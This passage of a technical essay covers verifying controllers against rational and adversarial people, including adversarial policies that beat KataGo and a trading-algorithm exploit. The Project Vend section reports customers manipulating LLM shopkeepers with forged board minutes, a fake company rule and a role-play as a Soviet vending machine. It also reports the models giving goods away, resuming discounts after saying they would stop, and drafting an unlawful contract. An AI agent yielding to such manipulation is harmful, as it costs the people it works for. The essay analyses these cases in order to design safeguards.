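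The drivers may have been pursuing the same goal throughout. In a single encounter, a driver's best response to a car that is already moving over is to slow down, but over 20 encounters it may be better to show early on that merging doesn't work. An engineer who solved the game for only one encounter would predict the wrong behaviour even with the right payoffs.

Sagheb and colleagues' remedy is to treat the person's strategy as a hidden part of the state that changes in response to the robot's actions. The robot estimates both the current strategy and how it is changing. In experiments with 11 people facing a drone and 20 driving a simulated car, robots using this method kept their influence better over more than 25 interactions. The method has the same difficulty as state augmentation, because the engineer again needs a model of how people learn.

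### Checking every equilibrium

Rational verification applies the idea of an equilibrium to proofs. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, define it as checking whether a property holds when the agents in a system choose strategies that form an equilibrium. Their central question, called E-Nash, is whether some Nash equilibrium σ of a game G produces a run that satisfies a property φ:

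Is there a σ in NE(G) such that the run of σ satisfies φ?

A guarantee requires φ to hold in every equilibrium, not just in some. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) presents EVE, a program that can check both conditions.

Suppose two drivers, Ann and Ben, meet at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge. A robotaxi is behind Ann, and a queue is behind Ben. A driver who goes first gets a payoff of 3, and one who waits while the other crosses gets 2. If both go or both wait, they are stuck and each get 0. The robotaxi's controller is fixed. It follows Ann if she goes and otherwise waits until the bridge is clear.

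| What the drivers do | Nash equilibrium? | Robotaxi crosses within 20 s | Robotaxi crosses within a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann goes, Ben waits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben goes, Ann waits | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both go | No | No | No |
| Both wait | No | No | No |

The robotaxi crosses within a minute in both equilibria in the table, but a worst-case proof of this would fail because the drivers could block the bridge. It crosses within 20 seconds in only one equilibrium, so an engineer who asked only whether some equilibrium meets that deadline (the E-Nash question) would be too optimistic.

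The answer also depends on which strategies the model allows. Gutierrez and colleagues allow only deterministic ones. If drivers may choose at random, there is a third equilibrium, in which each goes with probability 0.6. They then get stuck in 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of encounters, and the one-minute guarantee no longer holds.

Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023), in *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*, study the version closest to closed-loop verification. The controller is a leader with a fixed strategy, and the tool must show that the controller meets its specification against every rational response. They build the controller's memory into the game, which leaves the leader no choices, and then check every equilibrium among the remaining players. They argue that it can be easier to state what a person or a complicated robot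 is trying to achieve than to model how it behaves.

If no rational response exists, any controller passes the check. Brice gives an example of a game in which the leader always receives 0 and no subgame-perfect equilibrium exists. The leader's strategy passes a check that it guarantees more than 1, because there are no equilibria to test it against. He proposes testing the strategy against responses that are as rational as possible. To do this, he finds the smallest ε for which the game has an equilibrium where nobody can gain more than ε by changing strategy, and requires the property to hold in all such equilibria.

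These checks can take an enormous amount of computation. Engineers often write specifications in linear temporal logic, which can express properties such as "the cars never collide" and "the car eventually crosses". If the agents' goals are also in this logic, rational verification is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means that the running time can grow roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the problem. That is about 4 billion for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6. Gutierrez and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of players, the time becomes polynomial if formulas are restricted to the form "if these events keep recurring, those events keep recurring". This form is enough for many practical requirements.

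Brice and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide every case when each agent instead tries to keep a store, such as fuel or money, from running out. All these results concern games with finitely many positions, so an engineer would have to divide a road into cells before applying them to a car.

### Limiting the opponent to likely actions

A robot can learn from examples what people would do, rather than computing it from their goals, and keep the worst-case game for whatever the examples don't settle. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) does this with a method called SLIDE. In the paper's simulation, a robot arm and a human arm each reach for one of two mugs or two bottles on a table. Neither is given the other's target, and they must not collide.

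The starting point is a Hamilton–Jacobi game of the type described earlier, with a goal added. Let crash(x) be positive when the arms collide, and let goal(x) be zero or less once the robot has reached an object. With u for the robot's action, w for the human's and x′ for the next state, the value solves

V(x) = max{ crash(x), min{ goal(x), min_u max_{w∈W} V(x′) } }.

The robot can reach an object without colliding from any state where V is zero or less. The set W contains everything the human arm can physically do.

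SLIDE changes two things. It adds the robot's belief b about what the human is doing to the state, and it replaces W with a smaller set that depends on b and on the robot's own plan:

V(x, b) = max{ crash(x), min{ goal(x), min_u max_{w∈W(b, plan)} V(x′, b′) } }.

A neural network produces the smaller set. It takes the robot's planned movement for the next two seconds and predicts several ways the human might move, each with a probability. The method discards the unlikely ones and finds the smallest and largest actions in the rest. The imagined opponent may then choose any action between these limits. The full range was 20 units for each joint, and the smaller set averaged about 8. A network that wasn't given the robot's plan gave about 12.5, because it couldn't predict that the human would move out of the way.

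The researchers ran 1,000 trials with each controller.

| Controller | Collisions | Reached an object within 15 s | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Safety filter tuned by hand | 19.1% | 52.3% | 8.9 s |
| Full worst case | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Prediction that ignores the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE was 27 percent faster than the worst-case controller. It had 19 collisions and the worst-case controller had 14, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Using predictions that ignored the robot's plan saved hardly any time, so nearly all of the gain came from modelling the robot's influence on the person. For example, SLIDE would head for a bottle because the simulated person, who preferred to take a different type of object from the one the robot was taking, would switch to a mug.

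Even the worst-case controller collided in 1.4 percent of trials. A controller that solved the game exactly would never collide from a state it classed as safe, but these controllers are neural networks trained to approximate the solution. Pandya and colleagues recommend verifying the networks after training. Until someone does, the table only compares how the controllers performed in tests and doesn't guarantee that any of them is safe.

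They also tested SLIDE with simulated people unlike those in its training data. A stubborn person, who never changed objects, made no difference to the collision rate, which was 1.8 percent. The robot would try to influence this person, detect that it wasn't working and choose another object. With an adversarial person, who always went for the object the robot seemed to be targeting, the rate doubled to 3.8 percent. This adversary followed a simple rule and didn't search for the movement most likely to cause a collision, so a person who studied the robot could probably cause more collisions.

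### Going back to the worst case in time

Pandya and colleagues suggest switching to the worst-case controller when predictions get worse. Tian, Sun and colleagues had already built a monitor that does this for cars in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (2021). It assumes that a driver chooses a manoeuvre w with probability proportional to e^(βR(w)), where R(w) is how well the manoeuvre serves the driver and β is the driver's apparent rationality. The driver chooses at random when β = 0 and almost always picks the best option when β is very large.

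Suppose a driver approaching the roundabout can ease off, with a reward of 2, or speed up, with a reward of 0. At β = 2, the probability of speeding up is 1.8 percent under the model. If the monitor ignores anything below 5 percent, the car needs to guard only against a driver who eases off. When drivers start to act in ways that are unlikely under the model, the monitor lowers its estimate of β. At β = 0.5, the probability of speeding up is 27 percent, so the monitor includes it again. If β falls far enough, the car must again guard against everything the other driver could physically do. In tests on recorded traffic, this monitor was less cautious than conventional ones.

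But like the aircraft monitor, it may respond too late. Say the car enters the roundabout with the other car 20 metres away, which is enough if the other driver eases off. The other driver speeds up instead. After one second the monitor has detected this, but the other car is now 10.5 metres away and doing 11 m/s, and the car needs two more seconds to get clear. The worst-case controller gives no guarantee from that state.

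The model is a sound substitute for the worst case in two situations. In the first, the smaller set contains everything people will do, and the engineer has a reason to believe this that doesn't depend on people's habits. In the second, the car uses the model only to choose among actions that would still let it avoid a collision in the worst case. For example, it could edge up to the line and enter only if the other driver has slowed enough that even full acceleration would no longer cause a collision. If the prediction is wrong, the car stops at the line and loses a few seconds. The proof against collisions still uses the full set, and people's goals matter only for liveness.

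### Five ways to be wrong about people

An engineer who uses the smaller set for safety anyway may have the payoffs wrong. In the bridge game, a punishment worth 8 to 10 cents won't stop a driver who is late for a flight and would pay a dollar to go first. Payoffs estimated from recordings can also be wrong because behaviour reflects beliefs as well as wishes. Someone who leaves 9 metres when cutting in front of a human driver may like having that much space, or may be afraid that the other driver won't brake. Both explanations fit the recordings. If the engineer assumes the driver likes the space, the model predicts 9-metre gaps in front of every controller. But if the driver is actually afraid, the gap will shrink as soon as drivers learn that the car behind always brakes.

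Several equilibria may exist, as on both bridges. The payoffs don't determine which one a town's drivers will settle on, and the drivers could move from one to another without changing their goals, so a proof has to cover them all. Even a single person can have two equally good responses. A pedestrian who gains exactly nothing on average by crossing in front of a car may cross or wait, so a leader has no guarantee if it relies on the more convenient choice.

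People also make mistakes. In the bridge experiment, 17 of the 31 people who had bullied the punishing car did it again, although the simplified game suggests that it cost them money. Some probably hadn't yet connected the punishment with what they had done, and others may have enjoyed winning. An engineer can allow for errors by including every response that leaves the driver at most ε worse off than the best one would. With ε at 2 cents, the model of drivers who meet the cautious car includes both those who bully it and those who politely wait. As ε grows, the model includes more behaviour until it is the full worst case again, so the engineer has to decide how large an error to allow for.

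Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one person changing strategy alone, so it doesn't cover coalitions. Two drivers may gain by boxing in a robotaxi together even if neither would gain by acting alone. Brice studies a stricter condition, the strong secure equilibrium, in which no group can harm an outsider without also harming one of its own members. His example is three people who exchange goods repeatedly. If one helps another cheat the third, the victim stops trading with both, so the helper loses a trading partner and gains nothing. This deterrent depends on the three knowing one another and continuing to meet, so it wouldn't work on strangers who surround a car for five minutes and then leave.

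The hardest case is a person who will accept a loss to do harm. The man who attacked a Waymo in San Francisco had nothing obvious to gain, and a model in which drivers and pedestrians want to get somewhere would have given his behaviour a probability near zero. Brice's method can include such a person as a player who wins in every outcome. Nothing can deter this player, so the check has to cover everything they can do. An engineer could assume that at most one person near the car is like this and that the rest want to get home. The car would then be less cautious than if everyone were hostile, but the check would still have to assume the worst case for that one person.

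## Does testing against trained opponents cover the missing adaptation?

Testing against a trained opponent covers some of the missing adaptation. When the worst case is too hard to compute, an engineer can freeze the controller and let a learning program search for ways to beat it. If the program finds one, other people could learn to beat the controller too. If it finds nothing, the controller may be safe or the search may have been too weak. Relying on that result assumes that no future opponent will discover anything the trained one missed. In the board game Go, researchers have repeatedly found that the search was too weak.

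### How to train an opponent

Two players who both keep learning are hard to analyse because each faces an opponent whose behaviour keeps changing. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) removes this difficulty by holding one player fixed. When the controller K is fixed, the next state f(x, K(x), w) depends only on the current state x and the opponent's choice w. The opponent therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which the controller is part of the environment.

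The engineer copies the finished controller and switches off any learning in the copy. The opponent starts with random behaviour and plays the copy many times. It receives a reward when the controller fails and a penalty when the controller succeeds, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm makes the rewarded behaviour more common. When the opponent stops improving, the engineer freezes it too and measures how often it wins in new games. The opponent's strategy is called an adversarial policy because it was trained to make one particular controller do badly.

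Gleave and colleagues' opponent could see the controller's actions but not its code. They consider a frozen controller realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop changing it.

### Exploitability

Let J(K, g) be the average result of controller K against an opponent who follows rule g, and let g₀ be the rule ordinary opponents follow. A record of ordinary games measures J(K, g₀). Against a best response, the result falls to the minimum of J(K, g) over all g. The difference between the two is the most by which an engineer who trusts the record could overestimate the controller's result against opponents who adapt.

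Game theorists measure this gap from a fixed point, so that it doesn't depend on which opponents happened to turn up. They use the value of the game, v*, which is the best average result that any controller can guarantee. Exploitability is then

e(K) = v* − min_g J(K, g).

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes this as the amount that a best-responding adversary in a zero-sum game wins beyond its own game value.

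Suppose a program plays rock, paper, scissors for one point a game, choosing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. It breaks even against people who choose all three equally often. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, gaining 0.25 points per game on average. The value of the game is 0, so the program's exploitability is 0.25. A program that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, but it also breaks even against the people who choose equally. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle programs, and computes exact best responses in small games instead.

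Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ decision points, so nobody can compute a best response. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) uses a trained opponent ĝ instead. No opponent can do better than a best response, so v* − J(K, ĝ) is a lower bound on the true exploitability, and it can be a loose one. In poker tests, the trained opponent was not reliably better or worse than a search using hand-written poker knowledge, even against very simple players. Against a player who calls every bet, whose true exploitability is 2.33 big blinds per game, the trained opponent won 1.61, or 69 percent of that, and the search won 2.31. Against a player who acts at random, the trained opponent won 99 percent of the true exploitability and the search won 65 percent.

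Exploitability also does not reflect how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line scores the same as a program that always resigns. They suggest also reporting how much training an opponent needed.

### A blocker that never stands up

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play, in which a program improves by playing against versions of itself. In one contest, a humanoid runner had to get past a blocker and cross a line. An ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47 percent of games, while their adversarial blocker stopped it in 86 percent, after less than 3 percent as much training as the runner had received. This blocker never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

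The runner was reacting badly to what it observed of the blocker. When the researchers hid the blocker's position, the runner won 99 percent of games against the adversarial blocker. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 percent, so a tester who tried odd behaviour without searching for the kind that defeats the runner would have found nothing wrong.

Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87 percent to about 10 percent. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runner. The new adversaries lay flat and tripped the runner, and they won at least as often as the first one had.

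### The attack on KataGo

These robots were not very good at their games, so their vulnerability might have come from a lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and its search budget is the number of positions it examines per move, called visits. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. They trained their opponent against early, weak versions of KataGo first and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

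Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game with the adversary ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against a version of KataGo that played without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the defended version.

A new opponent, trained against the version of KataGo defended by the passing rule, won all 1,048 games when KataGo used no search. It also beat the version without the rule. This cyclic adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before the capture. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

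| KataGo's visits per move | Cyclic adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than any human. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search helps, but no practical amount would have made the program safe.

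The adversary loses to amateurs, so it didn't beat KataGo by being good at Go. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited this weakness. Years of ordinary play had provided a very good estimate of J(K, g₀) but no information about the best response.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, then studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other players have since used the attack on several other programs. These players adapted by copying an attack that a machine had found, without doing any search of their own.

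### Three defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 percent of its practice games with positions that contained such rings. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against a network that used 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and added two of their own. In the first, an adversary and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The second changed KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, to a transformer, the design used in large language models. The table shows how newly trained opponents did against these defences.

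| Defence | KataGo's visits per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network, different attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All but one of these opponents used a form of the ring attack. The exception, which won 91 percent of its games, got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and then exploited a rule against repeating positions. That weakness was new, and finding it took 6 percent as much computation as training the network.

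The arms race shows that success against known opponents can be misleading. With modest search, each new defender usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones. The next adversary then found a ring of a slightly different shape. Human players find the variants about equally easy to handle, but the defender's training on one shape did not reliably carry over to the next.

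The defences did make attacks harder. Attackers won less often at high search budgets and had to train for longer. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power. Their arms race used 18 times as much on finding attacks as on learning to stop them. They therefore hope that faster attack methods could eventually supply enough examples for a complete defence.

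### Defences since 2025

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a 2025 conference paper, Ju, Wu and colleagues alternate transformer layers with convolutional ones. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, this design cut the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70 to 24 percent. The design is better at recognising rings, but the games came from an adversary trained against KataGo, so the result is comparable to KataGo's wins over the old adversary in 2023 rather than its losses against new ones.

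KataGo's training site now lists a much stronger network from April 2026, and AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that a newer transformer network misreads complicated fights less often. Neither source describes a test against a newly trained adversary. The site's ratings come from about two million games between KataGo networks, so they measure strength against ordinary opponents. The attacks described above were tested on networks no newer than May 2024, so whether the 2026 networks are robust is an open question. Tseng and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume that a transformer solves the problem.

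Work on other games shows a similar pattern. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a Stackelberg-based defence in the video game StarCraft II. The defence can work with one attacker and one defender, but it collapsed once the attackers had retrained under different conditions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training against a varied population of opponents made policies harder to exploit than training alone did, but exploiters still beat one of the two-player methods it tested in more than 90 percent of games.

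Other drivers, unlike a Go opponent, don't want the controller to lose. An opponent rewarded only for crashes would learn to ram the car, and we would learn little about ordinary drivers from that. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) instead trains partners to look for weaknesses without simply sabotaging the task. In a cooperative cooking game, a policy that scored 240 with a copy of itself scored 4.6 with such a partner. An engineer could similarly reward simulated drivers for saving time to estimate the rule g_K that real drivers might settle on. The estimate would depend on getting the drivers' goals right, and the simulated drivers could discover only behavior that the simulator allows.

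### No losses in 3,000 games

Suppose a controller plays 3,000 games against a fixed set of opponents and never loses. If its true loss rate were p, the chance of no losses would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5 percent when p is 0.1 percent. We can therefore be 95 percent confident that the loss rate is below 0.1 percent, provided the games are independent and future opponents come from the same population.

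The same calculation for KataGo's 1,000 straight wins over the passing adversary gives a loss rate below 0.3 percent. That conclusion was sound for that adversary, but the next adversary won every game against the same version of KataGo without search. An opponent that looks for weaknesses isn't a random draw from the old population, so no number of extra games against that population would have helped.

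Testing many trained opponents is better, but the sample represents only the training method that produced it. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, studied attackers who tamper with a controller's observations. They found that the training settings that gave the strongest attacker against one controller often gave a weak one against another, so a tester who tries only a few settings can overestimate robustness. They used 2,328 attackers per controller, while earlier studies used 30 to 200. A controller that passes tests against trained opponents may still fail a different kind of search, such as the one described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), which trains no opponent and instead looks for situations in which a program makes mistakes.

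Tseng and colleagues trained a separate adversary, from an early starting point, against the final defender from their arms race. It won 81 percent of games when the defender used 512 visits, but its win rate stalled at 4 percent when the defender used 4,096. On that evidence alone, the defender would have looked fairly safe at high search budgets. But the last adversary from the arms race, which had a different training history, won 42 percent of games against the same defender at 65,536 visits.

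One successful attack refutes a claim of robustness. A failed search supports the claim only for the method and budget used, so an engineer should report both. A large budget is some reassurance, because a simulated opponent can practise far more than any driver. But drivers can copy an attack that somebody else has found, as the Go players did.

### From a learned value to a proof

Engineers also use trained opponents to approximate the value function of a Hamilton–Jacobi game that has too many state variables to solve exactly. The imagined human in SLIDE, for example, was learned. The approximation is a neural network V̂ that should be positive wherever the controller can stay safe. If the trained opponent misses the most dangerous behaviour, V̂ will be positive in some unsafe states.

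An engineer can repair this by checking the result instead of trusting the opponent. Let S be the set of states where V̂ is positive. The check has three parts:

1. Every permitted starting state is in S.
2. No bad state is in S.
3. For every x in S and every w in W, the next state f(x, K(x), w) is also in S.

If all three conditions hold, S is an invariant, and the closed loop never reaches a bad state. None of the conditions mentions the trained opponent, so this guarantee holds however weak the opponent was.

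In the cut-in example, suppose the trained opponent never learned to brake harder than 5 m/s², although W allows 7. If it cuts in 3.5 metres ahead at 14 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s², the cars miss each other by about 0.35 metres, so V̂ may be positive there. The third condition also covers braking at 7 m/s², which causes a crash from that state. Somewhere on the way to the crash, the car must leave S or enter a bad state inside S, so the check can't succeed. The engineer can then remove the unsafe states from S or train again with the harder braking included.

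Testing the third condition at sampled states isn't enough, so a verifier has to check whole regions at once. Andam and colleagues use one component of such a verifier, convex relaxation, which computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on a network's output over a range of inputs. If the lower limit on V̂ at the next state is positive for every region of S and every w, the third condition holds. The limits become looser as networks grow, so this is practical for small controllers but far from practical for KataGo.

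A narrower property can still be guaranteed against every opponent. The rule that Wang and colleagues added prevents KataGo from losing by passing too early, whatever its opponent has learned. They checked that the cyclic adversary never won this way.

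## Can customers, markets and regulators be treated as bounded adversaries?

An engineer can treat customers and traders as bounded adversaries when proving a narrow property, such as a limit on how much money a system can lose. Physics doesn't limit what a customer can write or how often a trader can place an order, so the limits have to apply to the system's own actions, such as the lowest price it may accept or the most it may spend. Regulators are harder to bound because they can change what counts as a failure. A proof against bounded adversaries assumes that the uncertainty set contains every move that matters and that the bad set stays the same.

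### A trading program that ignored the size of orders

Timber Hill, a unit of the US firm Interactive Brokers, used a program to trade shares on the Oslo stock exchange. The program offered to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and moved both prices as orders arrived. Finextra's *Norwegian day traders accused of breaking Timber Hill algo and manipulating prices* reports that police arrested two day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, over trades that began in November 2007. According to Information Age, each had independently worked out how the program responded to orders. Larsen told a newspaper, "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves."

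TradeWinds explains that the program moved its prices by the same amount after a small trade as after a large one. The traders bought smaller and smaller lots of rarely traded shares, which pushed the price up cheaply, and then sold their shares at a profit. They made about $50,000 on three companies.

This example uses invented numbers. The program sells at 100 kroner and buys at 99, and raises both prices by 0.50 after every purchase. A trader buys 1,000 shares in one order, then 100 more in ten small orders, and sells everything back in one order. The last column shows the same trades against a program that raises its prices in proportion to the size of the order, by 0.50 per 1,000 shares.

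| | Same step for every order | Step in proportion to size |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first 1,000 shares | 100,000 kr | 100,000 kr |
| Cost of the next 100 shares | 10,275 kr | 10,052 kr |
| Price the program then pays | 104.50 kr | 99.55 kr |
| Trader's profit or loss | +4,675 kr | −547 kr |

The second program defeats this trick but can still be exploited. A trader who buys 4,000 shares in one order at 100 kroner raises the program's buying price to 101, and can then sell them all back for a profit of 4,000 kroner.

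Timber Hill could have written down the worst-case set in advance, because an exchange's rules define what a valid order is. The set contains every sequence of valid orders, by any number of traders. One pricing rule is provably safe over this set. The program prices each share separately, according to how many shares it holds at that moment, and always buys a share back for 1 krone less than it charged at the same level of stock. If its stock ends the day where it began, every sale has a matching purchase at the same level, so the program gains 1 krone on each pair, even if traders know its code.

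That rule is expensive because the program isn't allowed to adjust its prices in response to news. If a company announces good results, the program keeps selling at the old price until its stock has run down. It would also need a separate limit on how much stock it can be left holding.

An easier option is to keep the flawed pricing rule and put hard limits around it. Suppose the program may never sell below 99 kroner or buy above 101, and may buy at most 1,000 shares a day. It then loses at most 2 kroner on each share it sells and buys back, or 2,000 kroner a day. But the limits can also prevent the program from buying, because nobody will sell to it at 101 kroner on a day when good news lifts the shares to 110.

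A position limit bounds the loss in only one direction. If the program holds at most 1,000 shares, bought at no more than 101 kroner each, it can't lose more than 101,000 kroner on them, even if the company goes bankrupt. But if it has sold 1,000 borrowed shares, it has to buy them back eventually, and there is no limit to how high the price could rise before then.

An engineer who left the traders' orders out of the set because market manipulation is illegal would have wrongly assumed that nobody could lawfully trade this way. In 2010 a court convicted both men, confiscated their profit, fined them, and gave Veiby a suspended sentence of 120 days and Larsen one of 90. They appealed successfully, prosecutors appealed in turn, and the Supreme Court cleared them, according to Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*. AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared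 of Wrongdoing* adds that two expert witnesses had described their trades as common market practice.

### A shopkeeper that gave in to customers

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the AI company's San Francisco office, run by a language model that staff nicknamed Claudius. Anthropic set up the shop with Andon Labs, which tests AI systems. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers over the chat service Slack.

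The customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees, soon learned that Claudius gave in when they asked. They talked it into giving them many discount codes, used the codes to argue down other prices, and got some items free, including a tungsten cube. One employee pointed out that a 25 percent staff discount made little sense when 99 percent of the customers were staff. Claudius announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but resumed within days. Anthropic reports that the shop's steepest loss came from buying many metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid.

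In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, showed Claudius what each item had cost, and made it research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic also added a second model, Seymour Cash, as manager. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, giveaways halved, and the business rarely had a losing week. But Cash tripled the number of refunds, doubled store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

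The fixes may not fully explain the fall in discounts, because the customers' behavior had changed too. Anthropic says they had begun to tire of asking for deals, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. Some tried to buy gold bars below the market price. One employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the manager.

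Anthropic then let outsiders try. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Joanna Stern, The Wall Street Journal, 2025) describes three weeks with Claudius in the newspaper's office. While it had only a handful of users, Claudius refused to order PlayStations or cigarettes. After nearly 70 journalists joined, one persuaded it over more than 140 messages that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it announced two hours of free goods. Another cited a fake company rule, and it cut every price to zero. By the end it was more than $1,000 in the red.

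The newer version, with Cash in charge, held out for a while. Then a reporter posted forged board minutes suspending Cash's authority. Claudius warned Cash that the minutes looked fabricated, but Cash eventually accepted them, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its instructions as the conversations grew longer. The head of Anthropic's testing team also told Stern that this model had fewer safeguards than those Anthropic offers its users.

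The worst-case set of inputs for Claudius, the shopkeeper, is any text and any file that Slack accepts. We can't prove that Claudius never agrees to a bad deal for every input in that set, because the set includes the messages that made Claudius give everything away. Leaving those messages out wouldn't help much, since no verifier can compute how a large language model would respond in every possible conversation.

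A proof can succeed if it doesn't depend on what Claudius agrees to. Suppose a separate checkout program refuses to sell any item for less than it cost, and a separate ordering program refuses any purchase that would bring the total cost of unsold goods above $200. Items that are stolen, spoiled or given away count as unsold forever. Since every item sold brings in at least its cost,

cash ≥ starting cash − cost of unsold goods ≥ starting cash − $200.

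This holds for every conversation, including one with a customer who has read Claudius's instructions. It is an invariant like the one in the cut-in proof.

The limits have to be in software that no message can change. Cash told Claudius not to sell anything at a margin below 50 percent, but that rule was only a message to a language model, and so were the forged minutes. The limits also have to cap the total loss. In the newspaper's office, the newer version could place orders of up to $80 without approval, but a limit on each order doesn't cap the total, because thirteen such orders come to $1,040.

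This guarantee prevents the shop from doing some sensible business. It can't mark down sandwiches on their last day or stock anything that costs more than $200. Customers who know about the cap can also get the shop to order $200 worth of goods that nobody wants, which leaves it with nothing else to sell even though the proof still holds.

The proof also assumes that the shop can lose money only through its checkout and its orders. When an employee proposed fixing the price of January's onions in advance, Cash drafted a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the shop paying the difference if the price rose. At $1.65 a pound, the shop would have owed $400. A colleague stopped the deal by pointing out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. For the $200 limit to hold, the company would have to ensure that nothing Claudius or Cash writes can commit it to a payment.

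People may try this without any practice. In 2026 Andon Labs opened a public shop in San Francisco with an AI manager called Luna. In Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, an employee there says that asking Luna for discounts is the most consistent thing customers do.

### When the rules for robotaxis change

A regulator can affect a proof by changing which states are bad or where and when the car may drive, even if the car, the controller and the traffic stay the same. Suppose an engineer has proved that no run from the starting states X₀ enters the bad set B. If the regulator halves the fleet or allows fewer trips at night, the cars start from only some of the states in X₀, so the proof still holds. If the regulator adds states to B, the engineer has to check whether the cars can reach them.

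A change to the controller caused the trouble between Waymo's robotaxis and school buses. Texas law already required drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and to remain stopped. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's filing with the US road safety regulator, the cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others would do. After that, some cars that were waiting for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this and no collisions. It had updated all 3,067 cars by 17 November and declared a recall in December.

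Engineers could have proved in advance that the car would obey the bus rule, because the rule restricts the car's own actions. They could add an interlock, a separate program that keeps a stopped car from moving until the bus's lights are off. The proof would be short, but it would assume that the car recognises the bus and its lights. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the assistant answered "No" and the car drove past the extended stop arms. If a remote assistant can release the interlock, the proof also assumes that the assistant is right. If nobody can release it, a car may wait indefinitely beside a bus whose lights are stuck on.

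The safety researcher Philip Koopman doubts Waymo's explanation. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he argues that in many of the videos the cars never visibly slowed down, so an interlock that starts once the car has stopped would have missed those cases. He wants Waymo to keep its cars away from buses that are loading, for example by avoiding their routes at those times or treating every stopped school bus as if its lights were on. That would remove the difficult starting states but make trips longer or fewer. Austin's school district had asked for something similar. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA asked Waymo in November 2025 whether it would comply, and Waymo declined.

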